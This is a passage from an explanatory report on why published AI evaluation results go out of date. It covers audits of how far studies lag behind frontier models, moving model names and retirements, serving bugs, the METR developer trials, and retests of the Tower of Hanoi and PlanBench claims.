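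Under a better rule, the defender would choose the model, settings, tools and budget before the test, and state what score on which tasks would count as success. In the 100-task example, the defender might predict that the strong model will solve at least 30 of the weak model's 60 failures. Solving 39 would confirm the prediction, and solving 12 would refute it. If it were refuted, the defender could name another system, but that would be a new prediction, and the old one would still count as wrong. The critic should also say in advance what result would change their mind. Otherwise, they could respond to every success by choosing a harder task.

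Testers can directly check some explanations for a model's failure. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by checking whether a model solves additional tasks when given more compute. Once it no longer does, too few tokens is not a good explanation for its remaining failures, at least with that harness.

Shumer predicted that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it would almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. No one could test this, because he never defined "kind of works" or "near perfectly". On the tax test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, from the autumn of 2026, even Claude Sonnet 5.5 met the pass mark in only about one attempt in ten. That doesn't refute Shumer, because he could reply that AI had not kind of worked on those tasks in February. He could have predicted instead that, on a fixed set of tax returns where GPT-5.2 met half of the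 marking criteria in February, the best public model would meet 95% of the criteria by August.

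## How far behind the frontier are published studies?

Early in 2026, researchers at Oxford University reported that AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how people asked their questions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose pointed out that the study covered only these three models. OpenAI had since moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026).

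Two large audits from 2026, one across several fields and the other in medicine, found that the models tested in published studies lag behind the newest ones, and that the gap is growing. The size of the gap is much less certain, because most papers leave out details needed to calculate it.

### An audit of 18,574 studies

Gringras and Salahshoor registered their analysis plan in advance and searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. The search returned 112,303 records. They kept the 18,574 in which researchers tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. They were most interested in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, but many studies fell outside these five fields.

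For each study, they calculated:

gap = ECI of the best model available to the public on the test date − ECI of the best model in the study

Only the strongest model in each study counted, which is generous to the researchers. About a third of the studies were excluded, mostly because none of their models had an ECI score. Among the remaining 12,668, the median gap was 10.45 points, and the middle half had gaps between about 1 and 17 points. Researchers tested the frontier model itself in 17% of these studies.

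The gap also appears on the two other scales the audit used as checks. It was 94 points on Chatbot Arena, so voters would prefer the frontier model's answer to that of the median study's model about 63% of the time. It was 5 points on the Artificial Analysis index.

### What ten points means

To convert ECI points into model generations, Gringras and Salahshoor compared four pairs of models, each from the same family and tier but roughly one major generation apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 9.9 points higher than Claude 3 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4 scored 16.3 points higher than Claude 3 Opus. The four differences averaged 12.3 points, which they rounded to 12. The median study was 10.45 points behind the frontier, or a little less than one generation. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period they audited, so that gap is about ten months of progress.

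If the weaker model scored 50% on a benchmark with the same slope as ARC-AGI, a gap of that size would put the frontier model at about 90%. On a benchmark with WeirdML's flatter slope, the frontier model would score only about 70%.

The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year. The frontier rose by 12.5 points a year, so the models that researchers tested improved about two-thirds as fast. The gap's growth was uneven. The median gap was 12.63 points for studies published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024, and 14.01 for 2025 and early 2026.

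GPT-4 probably explains much of this pattern. In 2023, most researchers tested either GPT-4, which was then the frontier, or GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scores 12.63 points lower. By 2024, more of them had switched to GPT-4, and few stronger models had come out. The first reasoning models raised the frontier quickly from September 2024, but the best model tested in a published study was still most often GPT-4 until the autumn of 2025.

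The median gap also varied by field and type of publication. It was 3.09 points in scientific reasoning and 12.63 in education. It was 2.91 for arXiv preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review, and 12.63 for journal articles.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), a much smaller audit, found a similar contrast in 40 papers and reports that came out between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints. Iacono picked the records for variety, so these figures don't estimate what is typical of the field. Preprints aren't always current either, as three that appeared on the same day in July 2026 had newest models between 455 and 722 days old.

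### Guessing when a test took place

The 10.45-point figure depends on assumed testing dates. Gringras and Salahshoor obtained usable full text for 4,757 studies, but only 877 of them (18.4%) stated when testing took place. For studies without a usable date, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later. Assuming an earlier date makes the gap smaller because the frontier models available for comparison were weaker.

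The table shows how the median changes under other assumptions. The last column converts each gap into months, using the frontier's average pace of 12.5 points a year.

| Assumption | Median gap, in ECI points | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Main estimate:** tests 180 days before publication, "ChatGPT" means GPT-3.5 | 10.45 | 10 |
| Tests on the day of publication | 14.84 | 14 |
| Tests 90 days before | 12.63 | 12 |
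| Tests 270 days before | 7.74 | 7 |
| Tests 365 days before | 3.83 | 4 |
| Only studies that state the date | 3.52 | 3 |
| "ChatGPT" can mean a newer model, depending on the date | 9.01 | 9 |
| Leave out every study that mentions "ChatGPT" without a version, even alongside other models | 7.49 | 7 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best OpenAI model on any ChatGPT plan at the time | 2.21 | 2 |

Hardly anyone runs a test on the day the paper comes out, but the first alternative is still useful because that is when readers first see the result. The 14.84 points are roughly the gap between the model in the median study and the best model that study's first readers could have used.

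The 3.52-point figure comes from 746 studies with stated testing dates, so it doesn't depend on assumed dates. If those studies are typical, the main estimate is about three times too high, perhaps because much of the testing happened well over 180 days before publication. But they may not be typical, because studies with available full text were more likely to be from 2023 and 2024, and the gap was unusually small in 2024. The mix of fields also differs, since medical researchers stated the date in 28% of papers and coding researchers in only 5%. One way to settle this would be to apply the 180-day assumption to the same 746 studies, ignoring their stated dates, and compare the result with 3.52.

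The estimated growth of the gap also depends on the assumed test date. It ranges from 1.83 points a year, if testing took place a year before publication, to 6.03 points, if it took place on the day of publication. Both the gap and its growth stayed positive under every date assumption on all three scales, so the finding that studies trail the frontier is much firmer than any single estimate of how far behind they are.

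### Studies that say only "ChatGPT"

In 1,897 of the 12,668 studies, the best model the audit could identify was "ChatGPT", with no version given. Gringras and Salahshoor counted all of these as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, regardless of when the test took place. This affects the audit's finding that 995 studies from 2025 and early 2026 had tested nothing better than GPT-3.5. Only 207 of those studies named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and most of the others didn't specify a version of ChatGPT.

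For 189 of the studies, the full text specified which OpenAI model was used. It was better than the assumed GPT-3.5 in 119 cases, equally good in 70, and never worse. So when the assumption is wrong, it makes the study look more outdated than it was. Using the specified models left the overall median at 10.45, but these 189 are only a tenth of the studies in question.

The opposite assumption, that everyone used the best model in ChatGPT on any plan, cuts the median to 2.21 points. This is too generous, because researchers used a model older than GPT-4o in 46 of the 75 tests that were run after GPT-4o came out and whose full text identified the OpenAI model. The two intermediate treatments, which give medians of 9.01 and 7.49, seem more reasonable. A study's assumed date and assumed model can also both be wrong, so the true median could be lower than either correction alone suggests.

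### The gap within a model family

The audit also tried to isolate the effect of choosing a lower tier. It compared each study's best model with a stronger one from the same family that was available at the time of the test and had come out within 90 days of it. Among the 4,014 studies for which such a model existed, the median difference was 12.63 points.

This is the audit's weakest result. The comparison included only studies whose model had a stronger sibling, so the difference had to be positive. One pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, accounts for 2,588 of the 4,014 comparisons. In the audit's data, their versions are exactly 90 days apart, the maximum allowed. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, and using that date excludes the pair and reduces the median difference to 8.54. On the Artificial Analysis index, the median difference is zero.

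Many of the GPT-3.5 entries also come from studies that named the model only as "ChatGPT". Excluding all such studies leaves 1,981 comparisons, about half the original number. The result shows that GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5, which nobody disputes, but we can't infer much from it about how often researchers today choose a cheap model over a strong one.

### A language model read the papers

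Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen 112,303 records, too many for two people to read closely. It processed each title and abstract to determine whether the study belonged in the audit and to record details such as the models tested and the wording of the conclusion. Where full text was available, it also searched for the evaluation date and settings. They had planned to use GPT-5.4 mini, but DeepSeek's model cost about 7% as much per token.

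To check the reader, the two researchers coded a sample of 450 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Their plan required a kappa of at least 0.80 on which model was the main one in a study. They reached 0.681, and the plan required them to stop. They continued because the check they ran measured agreement on whether a paper named any model, which gave 0.896. Three language models that read the same papers chose the same main model 79.2% of the time, just under the required 80%, and the researchers did not stop for this either.

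These failures probably distorted the headline result less than the assumed dates did. The final analysis mechanically takes the highest-scoring model from the list that the reader extracts. Lists from different language models usually led to the same choice (kappa of about 0.88 to 0.92). Taking the weakest listed model instead would raise the median gap from 10.45 to 14.01. But the rule cannot recover a model that the reader left off the list, and the language models that checked the reader's work may have overlooked the same things.

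In two subject areas where the researchers checked, the search had found about 60% of the relevant studies. The studies it missed were, if anything, slightly further behind the frontier.

### What the papers leave out

A careful reader might be able to allow for an older study's age and settings, but only if the authors reported them. The audit looked for these details in the full texts.

| Detail | Share of relevant papers that report it |
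|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Reasoning mode, for models that have one | 21.2% |
| Evaluation date | 18.4% |
| Use of tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

The reasoning figure comes from 111 of 524 papers. Only 2.2% of abstracts reported the mode, but abstracts have little room for settings, so the full-text figure is fairer. Researchers seem to report the settings that were customary before reasoning models existed. The share of papers that reported every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026, while the share that reported an evaluation date showed no clear trend.

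Papers in better journals may be more likely to report when they queried a model. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, who found a query date in 50.9% of 159 papers from leading medical journals. Gringras and Salahshoor's own sample covers journals of every rank.

Many abstracts also draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. DeepSeek's model classified about 42% of abstracts this way, but the hand-coded sample showed that it missed roughly a quarter of the abstracts that made general claims and wrongly included about one in twenty of the others. Correcting for these errors gives an estimate of 52.5%, plus or minus about five points. The two researchers sometimes disagreed about what counted as a general claim, and the estimate would be 50.2% using one's labels and 58.6% using the other's. The odds of a general claim rose by 23% with each year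 of publication.

The audit treats a general claim based on the best models from several companies the same as one based on a single small model. A stricter measure counts only studies whose best model was at least 12 points behind the frontier, whose authors left out or neglected important settings, and whose abstract generalized about AI without comparing it with people. In the fields where readers would expect a human comparison, 8.9% of studies met all three conditions.

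### Negative studies did not use older models

People who defend AI against a critical study often suspect that its authors tested an outdated model. Gringras and Salahshoor predicted, as one of their three main hypotheses, that studies with negative conclusions would have larger gaps than studies with positive ones, after allowing for field, year and journal.

The data did not support the prediction. Negative studies had a gap 0.29 points smaller than positive ones (95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger). Even a gap 0.20 points larger would amount to only about six days of frontier progress. Across this literature, readers therefore have no reason to assume that a negative study used a more outdated model than a positive one.

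Results differed in some subgroups. Negative studies were further behind in journals (by 0.90 points) and among papers from 2024 (by 0.76), but closer to the frontier among arXiv preprints (by 1.72) and papers from 2025 onwards (by 0.89). The researchers ran 14 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few could differ by chance, and all of these differences are small next to a 10-point gap. The labels were also imperfect. DeepSeek's model agreed with the hand-coded sample on whether a conclusion was negative or positive with a kappa of 0.723, slightly below the planned minimum of 0.75.

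A stronger model might still have given different results. Researchers choose their own tasks and criteria for success, so a team testing an old model on an easy task can reach a more positive conclusion than a team testing a new model on a hard one. But anyone who discounts a critical study because its model was old should also discount an enthusiastic study whose model was equally old.

### From 80.8% to 9.9%

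The audit uses SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, to illustrate how the effects of old models and poor settings might combine. It starts with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 80.8% of the problems with high reasoning effort and a good harness. It then applies nine downgrades in turn, each reducing the score to a fraction of what it was. Together they leave 12.3% of the original score, for a final score of 9.9%.

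That final score is an estimate. Three of the nine steps use real results from the benchmark, but each also switches to an older model (from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so these steps can't show how much settings alone would lower the score. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the other six from the closest published comparisons, one of which was between models from different companies.

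Multiplying the fractions also assumes that the downgrades don't affect each other, but more reasoning, for instance, can partly make up for a simpler harness. Small errors in the fractions also compound. If each of the six estimated fractions were a tenth larger, the result would be about 17.5% instead of 9.9%. The example makes it plausible that several modest handicaps can produce a very poor result, but the 71-point drop is not a measurement of how much bad settings lower scores.

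### Medical studies from 2023 to 2026

The medical audit measures time instead of ability. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, dated January 2023 to June 2026. They used no language model. A program searched each title and abstract for the names of 53 model families and calculated:

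lag = quarter of publication − quarter of the latest release, by that date, in any family the record names

Among the 5,775 records for which a lag could be calculated, the average lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

Some of that rise would have happened even if researchers had kept choosing models in the same way, because a model family with no new releases gets one quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore calculated that the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter if researchers had kept the mix of families they used in 2023. It actually grew by 0.329, which is 56% less. Medical researchers were moving to newer models, but at only a little over half the speed needed to stop the lag from growing.

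The way the program assigns releases can make a lag too short or too long. Suppose that three papers came out in the second quarter of 2026:

- The first names GPT-4. The program assigns it the latest release in that family, GPT-4.1 from the second quarter of 2025, so its lag is 4 quarters. If the researchers really used the original GPT-4, the true figure is 13.
- The second says only "ChatGPT". The program counts this as GPT-3.5, last updated in early 2023, so its lag is 13 quarters. If ChatGPT was running GPT-5.2 when the researchers tested it, the true figure is 2.
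- The third is about GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. The table of releases stops at the end of 2025, so the program treats the model as GPT-5.2 and records a lag of 2 quarters instead of 1.

The "ChatGPT" rule matters most, because 2,070 records name GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT, with a median lag of eight quarters. The rule makes the overall lag look longer, and the effect grows each year as the assumed model ages while the real product gets updates. Bin Tareaf and colleagues discuss several possible errors in how the program recognizes names, but not this one. The rise in lag is still unlikely to be entirely an artefact, because the lag also grew by 0.237 quarters per quarter among the 3,468 records that name a model family with releases since the start of 2024.

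### Did the trials choose old models?

Randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the AI, are usually the strongest evidence about a medical tool. They also used some of the oldest models. The median trial used a model family last updated seven quarters before publication, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. After adjustment for publication date, trials were 4.62 quarters behind ordinary empirical studies. The difference was 1.57 quarters when the researchers used a second method based on averages instead of medians, and it was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

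Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in trials more to the choice of model than to slow research, although a trial takes one to two years from design to publication. Of the 58 trials that named a model, 62% studied a family that the researchers classed as discontinued, meaning that it had had no release since the end of 2023. The figure for preprints was 16%. Among studies of families that were still getting updates, trials were only 0.02 quarters further behind than other studies. The researchers reason that if slowness were the main cause, trials of current families would also have been further behind. They conclude that trial designers could largely fix the problem by choosing newer models or by designing trials so that the model can be replaced during the study.

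That comparison rests on 22 trials, 11 of which named GPT-4. The researchers acknowledge that so few trials could reveal only a large difference.

A bigger problem is that the lag formula depends on the model family and the publication date, and ignores when the testing took place. A trial that spent two years on the original GPT-4 gets the same lag as a preprint about GPT-4.1 that took two weeks, provided both came out in the same quarter and named no newer family. Within a family, slow research doesn't affect the calculated lag, so the near-zero difference was to be expected whether or not the trials were slow.

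A slow trial can also look like a poor choice of model. A team that began a trial with ChatGPT in early 2023 was using a current product, but if the results appeared in 2025, the audit would count it as a study of a discontinued family. The "ChatGPT" rule could also inflate the 62%. Only half of the trials that named a model gave a version or similar detail in the title or abstract, so some of those in the discontinued group may have used a newer version of ChatGPT. The full papers may have given the version, but the program did not read them. Model choice may well be part of the explanation, since 16% of even the quickest studies were about discontinued families, but the data don't show that it matters more than the time a trial takes.

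### Would a newer model have changed the conclusions?

Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the tested models were from the frontier, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured how long ago developers had released them. Neither team reran a study with a better model, so their audits can't show whether a better model would change any particular published conclusion, or what share of conclusions it would change.

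Release dates alone don't show how far behind the frontier a study's models are, either. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, a study across several medical centers, grouped models by release date. Later groups generally had higher average scores, and the latest group had the highest, but models within each group still differed substantially. The study therefore warns against using a recent release date as a substitute for testing clinical performance.

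How far a study is behind the frontier depends on the finding, as the Oxford study shows. If people got bad advice because they left out important symptoms, a newer model might help very little by knowing more medicine but a lot by asking better questions. Readers can't tell from GPT-4o's age how much GPT-5.2 would help. Researchers would have to test both models with new participants and the same medical scenarios to find out.

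## How does a test result go out of date?

A test result can go out of date because the tested system changes or because better systems appear. If the system changes but keeps its product name, someone who repeats the test may get a different result. A user who notices that a chatbot answers differently from last month usually can't tell whether the company has released a new model, changed a setting or introduced a fault. If the system stays the same while better ones appear, the result is still true of that system but becomes a worse guide to what AI can do.

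### Names that move

Developers who use a model through an API select it by name. Some names refer to a single snapshot, while others are aliases that the provider can redirect to a newer one. In 2025, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company typically moved its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot. Anthropic also promised that snapshots with the same date were identical on every cloud platform and did not change.

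A model's name may not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, and claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot. But Anthropic left out the date from the 4.6 generation onwards, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot even though it looks like an alias. Anthropic says that mistaking these undated names for aliases is a common misconception.

OpenAI intends the model name chat-latest to point to different models over time. It pointed the name to a new snapshot on 6 August 2026, according to its *Changelog*, so two researchers who tested "chat-latest" a week apart that month may have tested different models. The model behind an ordinary name can also change. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API and kept the name. Some changes may not be announced. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's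 developer forum, one user complained that the company had quietly redirected the names of its audio models.

A new model name doesn't guarantee a new answer, either. When Horrocks repeated the car-wash question in May 2026 with thinking off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. He treats this as one shared response, not four independent failures. Counting each version separately would give the false impression that the finding had held through three upgrades.

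### Old models disappear

Companies eventually retire their models, and then nobody outside the company can repeat a test on them. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail after it is retired. The retirement date can differ between cloud platforms. Anthropic has also warned that models are likely to become less reliable after it marks them for retirement, so a retest shortly before the retirement date may not match the original conditions.

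Sixty days is short compared with the time needed to publish a study. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview in February 2025 and removed it from the API on 14 July, according to *Deprecation notice*, a list that users compiled on the company's forum. A paper on GPT-4.5 that took six months to appear would have described a model its readers could no longer use through the API. Names that end in "latest" expire too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 1 December 2026 as the shutdown date for chatgpt-image-latest.

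Retiring a model also makes later tests harder to interpret. A researcher testing a newer model would ideally run the old one too, to check that the repeated procedure still produces the original score. Without the old model, the researcher can't rule out that a difference in scores came from a small change in the prompt or the marking.

### Faults and changed settings

A snapshot fixes a model's parameters, but the model's answers also depend on the hardware and software that run it. In 2023, OpenAI's users argued about this in *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies*. One insisted that the API models were meant to be static and that any change would be a bug.

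Bugs that degrade a model's answers can last for weeks. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice from Anthropic about one that degraded a small share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025, with a growing effect in the final week. Another affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic had already reported faults that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. In the worst hour, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

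Suppose that Sonnet 4 normally answered 80% of a tester's questions correctly and a bug halved its accuracy on the requests it affected. During the worst hour, its overall score would have been 73.6%. A tester could easily mistake that drop for a real difference between two models.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by giving them a worse model at busy times. Willison reported that the company denied this in its postmortem and blamed the bugs alone. But its first notices were incomplete. Anthropic did not add Opus 3 to the affected models until 12 September, a week after the second bug had ended, according to its *Model output quality* (2025).

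Users of Claude Code had a different problem in March and April 2026, when the models stayed the same but Anthropic made three changes to the software around them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates, so readers can work out what someone using Opus 4.6 at default settings would have been testing on a given day.

| Dates in 2026 | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 |
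|---|---|
| Until 4 March | High reasoning effort |
| 4–26 March | Medium effort |
| 26 March–7 April | Medium effort, with a bug that discarded earlier reasoning |
| 7–10 April | High effort, with the same bug |
| 10–16 April | High effort |
| 16–20 April | High effort, with an instruction to write less |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. It notified users, but most kept the new default. The bug came from an attempt to save computing. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, it did so at every turn for the rest of the session, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. A tester who never left a session idle that long would not have seen the bug.

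The instruction to be brief limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm. When Anthropic later ran a wider set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. None of the three changes affected the API, so a researcher who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in those weeks would have missed them all.

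### The same weights on different hosts

A model's published weights stay the same, but the companies that host it can run it differently. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a set of competition mathematics problems through a range of hosts. The model scored 93.3% on several hosts, but 83.3% on Amazon and 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been using an older version of the serving software, which ignored the tester's request for high reasoning effort and used medium.

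A company can also offer a model under the same name in two products. In the thread *The Gap Between Gemini App and Google AI Studio Is a Chasm*, paying users complained that Gemini 3.0 Pro seemed flatter and less capable in the consumer app than in Google's tool for developers. They did not compare the two blind, so the thread is weak evidence that the app's answers were worse. But one user pointed out that the developer tool lets people edit or delete earlier messages, which changes what the model reads.

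### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to how models change in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They gave the same questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4. When they asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less capable.

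Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that a change in behavior is not a loss of capability. Every number in the original test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". They argued that GPT-4 had mostly switched from one guess to the other. The programs failed because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test ran those marks as part of the program. Without them, the June code did better than the March code.

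Chen and colleagues later added as many composite numbers as primes. On this test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51% with the June version, about what a model would score by always giving the same answer. They attributed the drop partly to that version following an instruction to reason step by step less often. GPT-4 had become worse at the question as they asked it, but a different prompt might have recovered the ability. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that such changes matter to users. Software that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have broken in June, even if the code itself was good.

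### Do AI tools slow developers down?

Even when the old system hasn't changed, a test result can be out of date if a newer system would change the conclusion. Audits of how far studies lag can't show whether it would, so someone has to repeat the test on the newer system.

METR did so with its trial of software developers. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and chance decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. In August, METR began a second trial with newer tools, for which it recruited ten of the original developers and 47 others. METR (2026) published these estimates:

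| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Among the returning developers, the estimate moved from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up. The two intervals overlap only between 2% and 9% slower, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole change. But METR had also cut the developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Some ran several agents at once or did other work while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

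The biggest problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they kept tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If a developer has ten tasks, and AI saves 90% of the time on two of them and nothing on the rest, the average saving is 18%. If the developer holds back those two tasks, the trial will measure a saving of zero.

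METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tried to estimate the effect of the missing tasks and developers. Under assumptions chosen to favor large benefits, the estimated overall speed-up rose from about 6% to 20%.

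The first result is still valid for those developers and tools in early 2025, but it no longer supports the claim that AI slows experienced developers down. The second trial didn't produce a reliable figure to replace the first result, and METR is redesigning the study.

### The Tower of Hanoi, again and again

In June 2025, a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many people read as a verdict on AI reasoning. The team gave models puzzles whose difficulty it could raise one step at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

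Each model had 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for the Claude and DeepSeek models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks (31 moves) and almost never with eight (255 moves). The models reasoned less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution method did not help. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* took the results to mean that even the latest reasoning models could not reliably reason beyond the kinds of problems they had trained on.

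One part of the study included puzzles that no model could have solved. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The Apple team used a three-person boat for all the larger groups, but the puzzle can't be solved with that boat for more than five pairs. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. It solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat, but often failed with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

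The flaw doesn't explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also failed a solvable puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat, which takes 11 moves, while Gemini easily solved puzzles with that boat. The two models came out about a month apart, so the difference between them is weak evidence of progress over time.

The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suspected that the models had failed because the full list of moves was too long to write, so they asked Gemini for a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks. When they had two copies of the model take turns, the pair struggled with four or more disks, often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

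Other researchers got past eight disks by changing the task or the harness:

- *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked for a program that would print the moves. In preliminary tests, models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this very accurately for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens. Writing out all 32,767 moves within Apple's limit would have left fewer than two tokens per move.
- *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solved 20 disks, just over a million moves, without a mistake. The harness asked for one move at a time and kept sampling answers until one led every other by a set number of votes. If a single answer is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a lead of four votes lets through at most about one wrong move in 96 million.

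These successes show that AI systems can solve large versions of the puzzle, but they don't contradict Apple's finding about a model that has to write out every move itself.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, came closer to a straightforward retest. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and five other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles with increasing levels of difficulty. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. GPT-5 Pro failed there but passed all six levels of a logic puzzle that most of the others failed from the third level on. Newer models reached harder levels on some puzzles but still failed eventually on most of them. However, the researchers did not raise the token budget for harder levels, so some models may have run out of tokens.

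### Why long solutions fail

A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly even if the model is still reasoning. Utsho and colleagues point out that if each move has probability *p* of being right, a solution of *L* moves has a probability of about *p*ᴸ. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% of the time with ten and less than 2% of the time with 12.

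This formula can't fully account for Apple's results. A model that solves the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time makes about one error in 600 moves, and at that rate it should solve the eight-disk puzzle 66% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score was close to zero, so its errors must have become more frequent as the solutions got longer. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes the collapse to small errors that build up inside the model. One of its tests gave a model the exact rule for choosing each move and shuffled the disk labels to rule out memorized solutions. Accuracy still collapsed when the list of moves was long enough.

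Frontier models from 2026 have the same weakness on other long problems. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus on problems of increasing depth, roughly the number of steps that build on one another. Without tools, Sol solved all ten problems at depth 15 and Opus solved six. At depth 127, each solved 3 out of 100. At depth 255, Sol solved one and Opus none. Performance largely recovered when the models could write and run code. In one case, the success rate rose from 1% to at least 88%.

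The conclusion that held up is therefore narrower than the 2025 headlines. A language model that must carry out a very long calculation in text, without tools or checks, will eventually make a mistake, at a length that varies by model and puzzle.

### From "can't plan" to 97%

An earlier claim about planning went out of date much faster. In the PlanBench benchmark, a model has to find a series of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal, such as restacking blocks in a given order. One version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words so that a model can't rely on familiar descriptions. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that no ordinary language model had solved even 5% of these problems. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 52.8%.

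*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models on four PlanBench datasets, including Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 3 Flash, a small and fast model, solved about 97% of the problems without help, and its scores varied little between datasets. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, and its scores varied much more. GPT-5.4 scored 100% on three datasets with a harness that translated the problems into a formal planning language, but did far worse alone. The old conclusion therefore no longer held for one small model, although a larger model still needed help.

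The prompts and samples may have differed from those in 2024, and PlanBench had been public for years, so companies may have trained on similar problems. That is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) compared language models with planning programs on problems that included stacks of up to 477 blocks, and reached the conclusion in its title.

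### When the model is not the bottleneck

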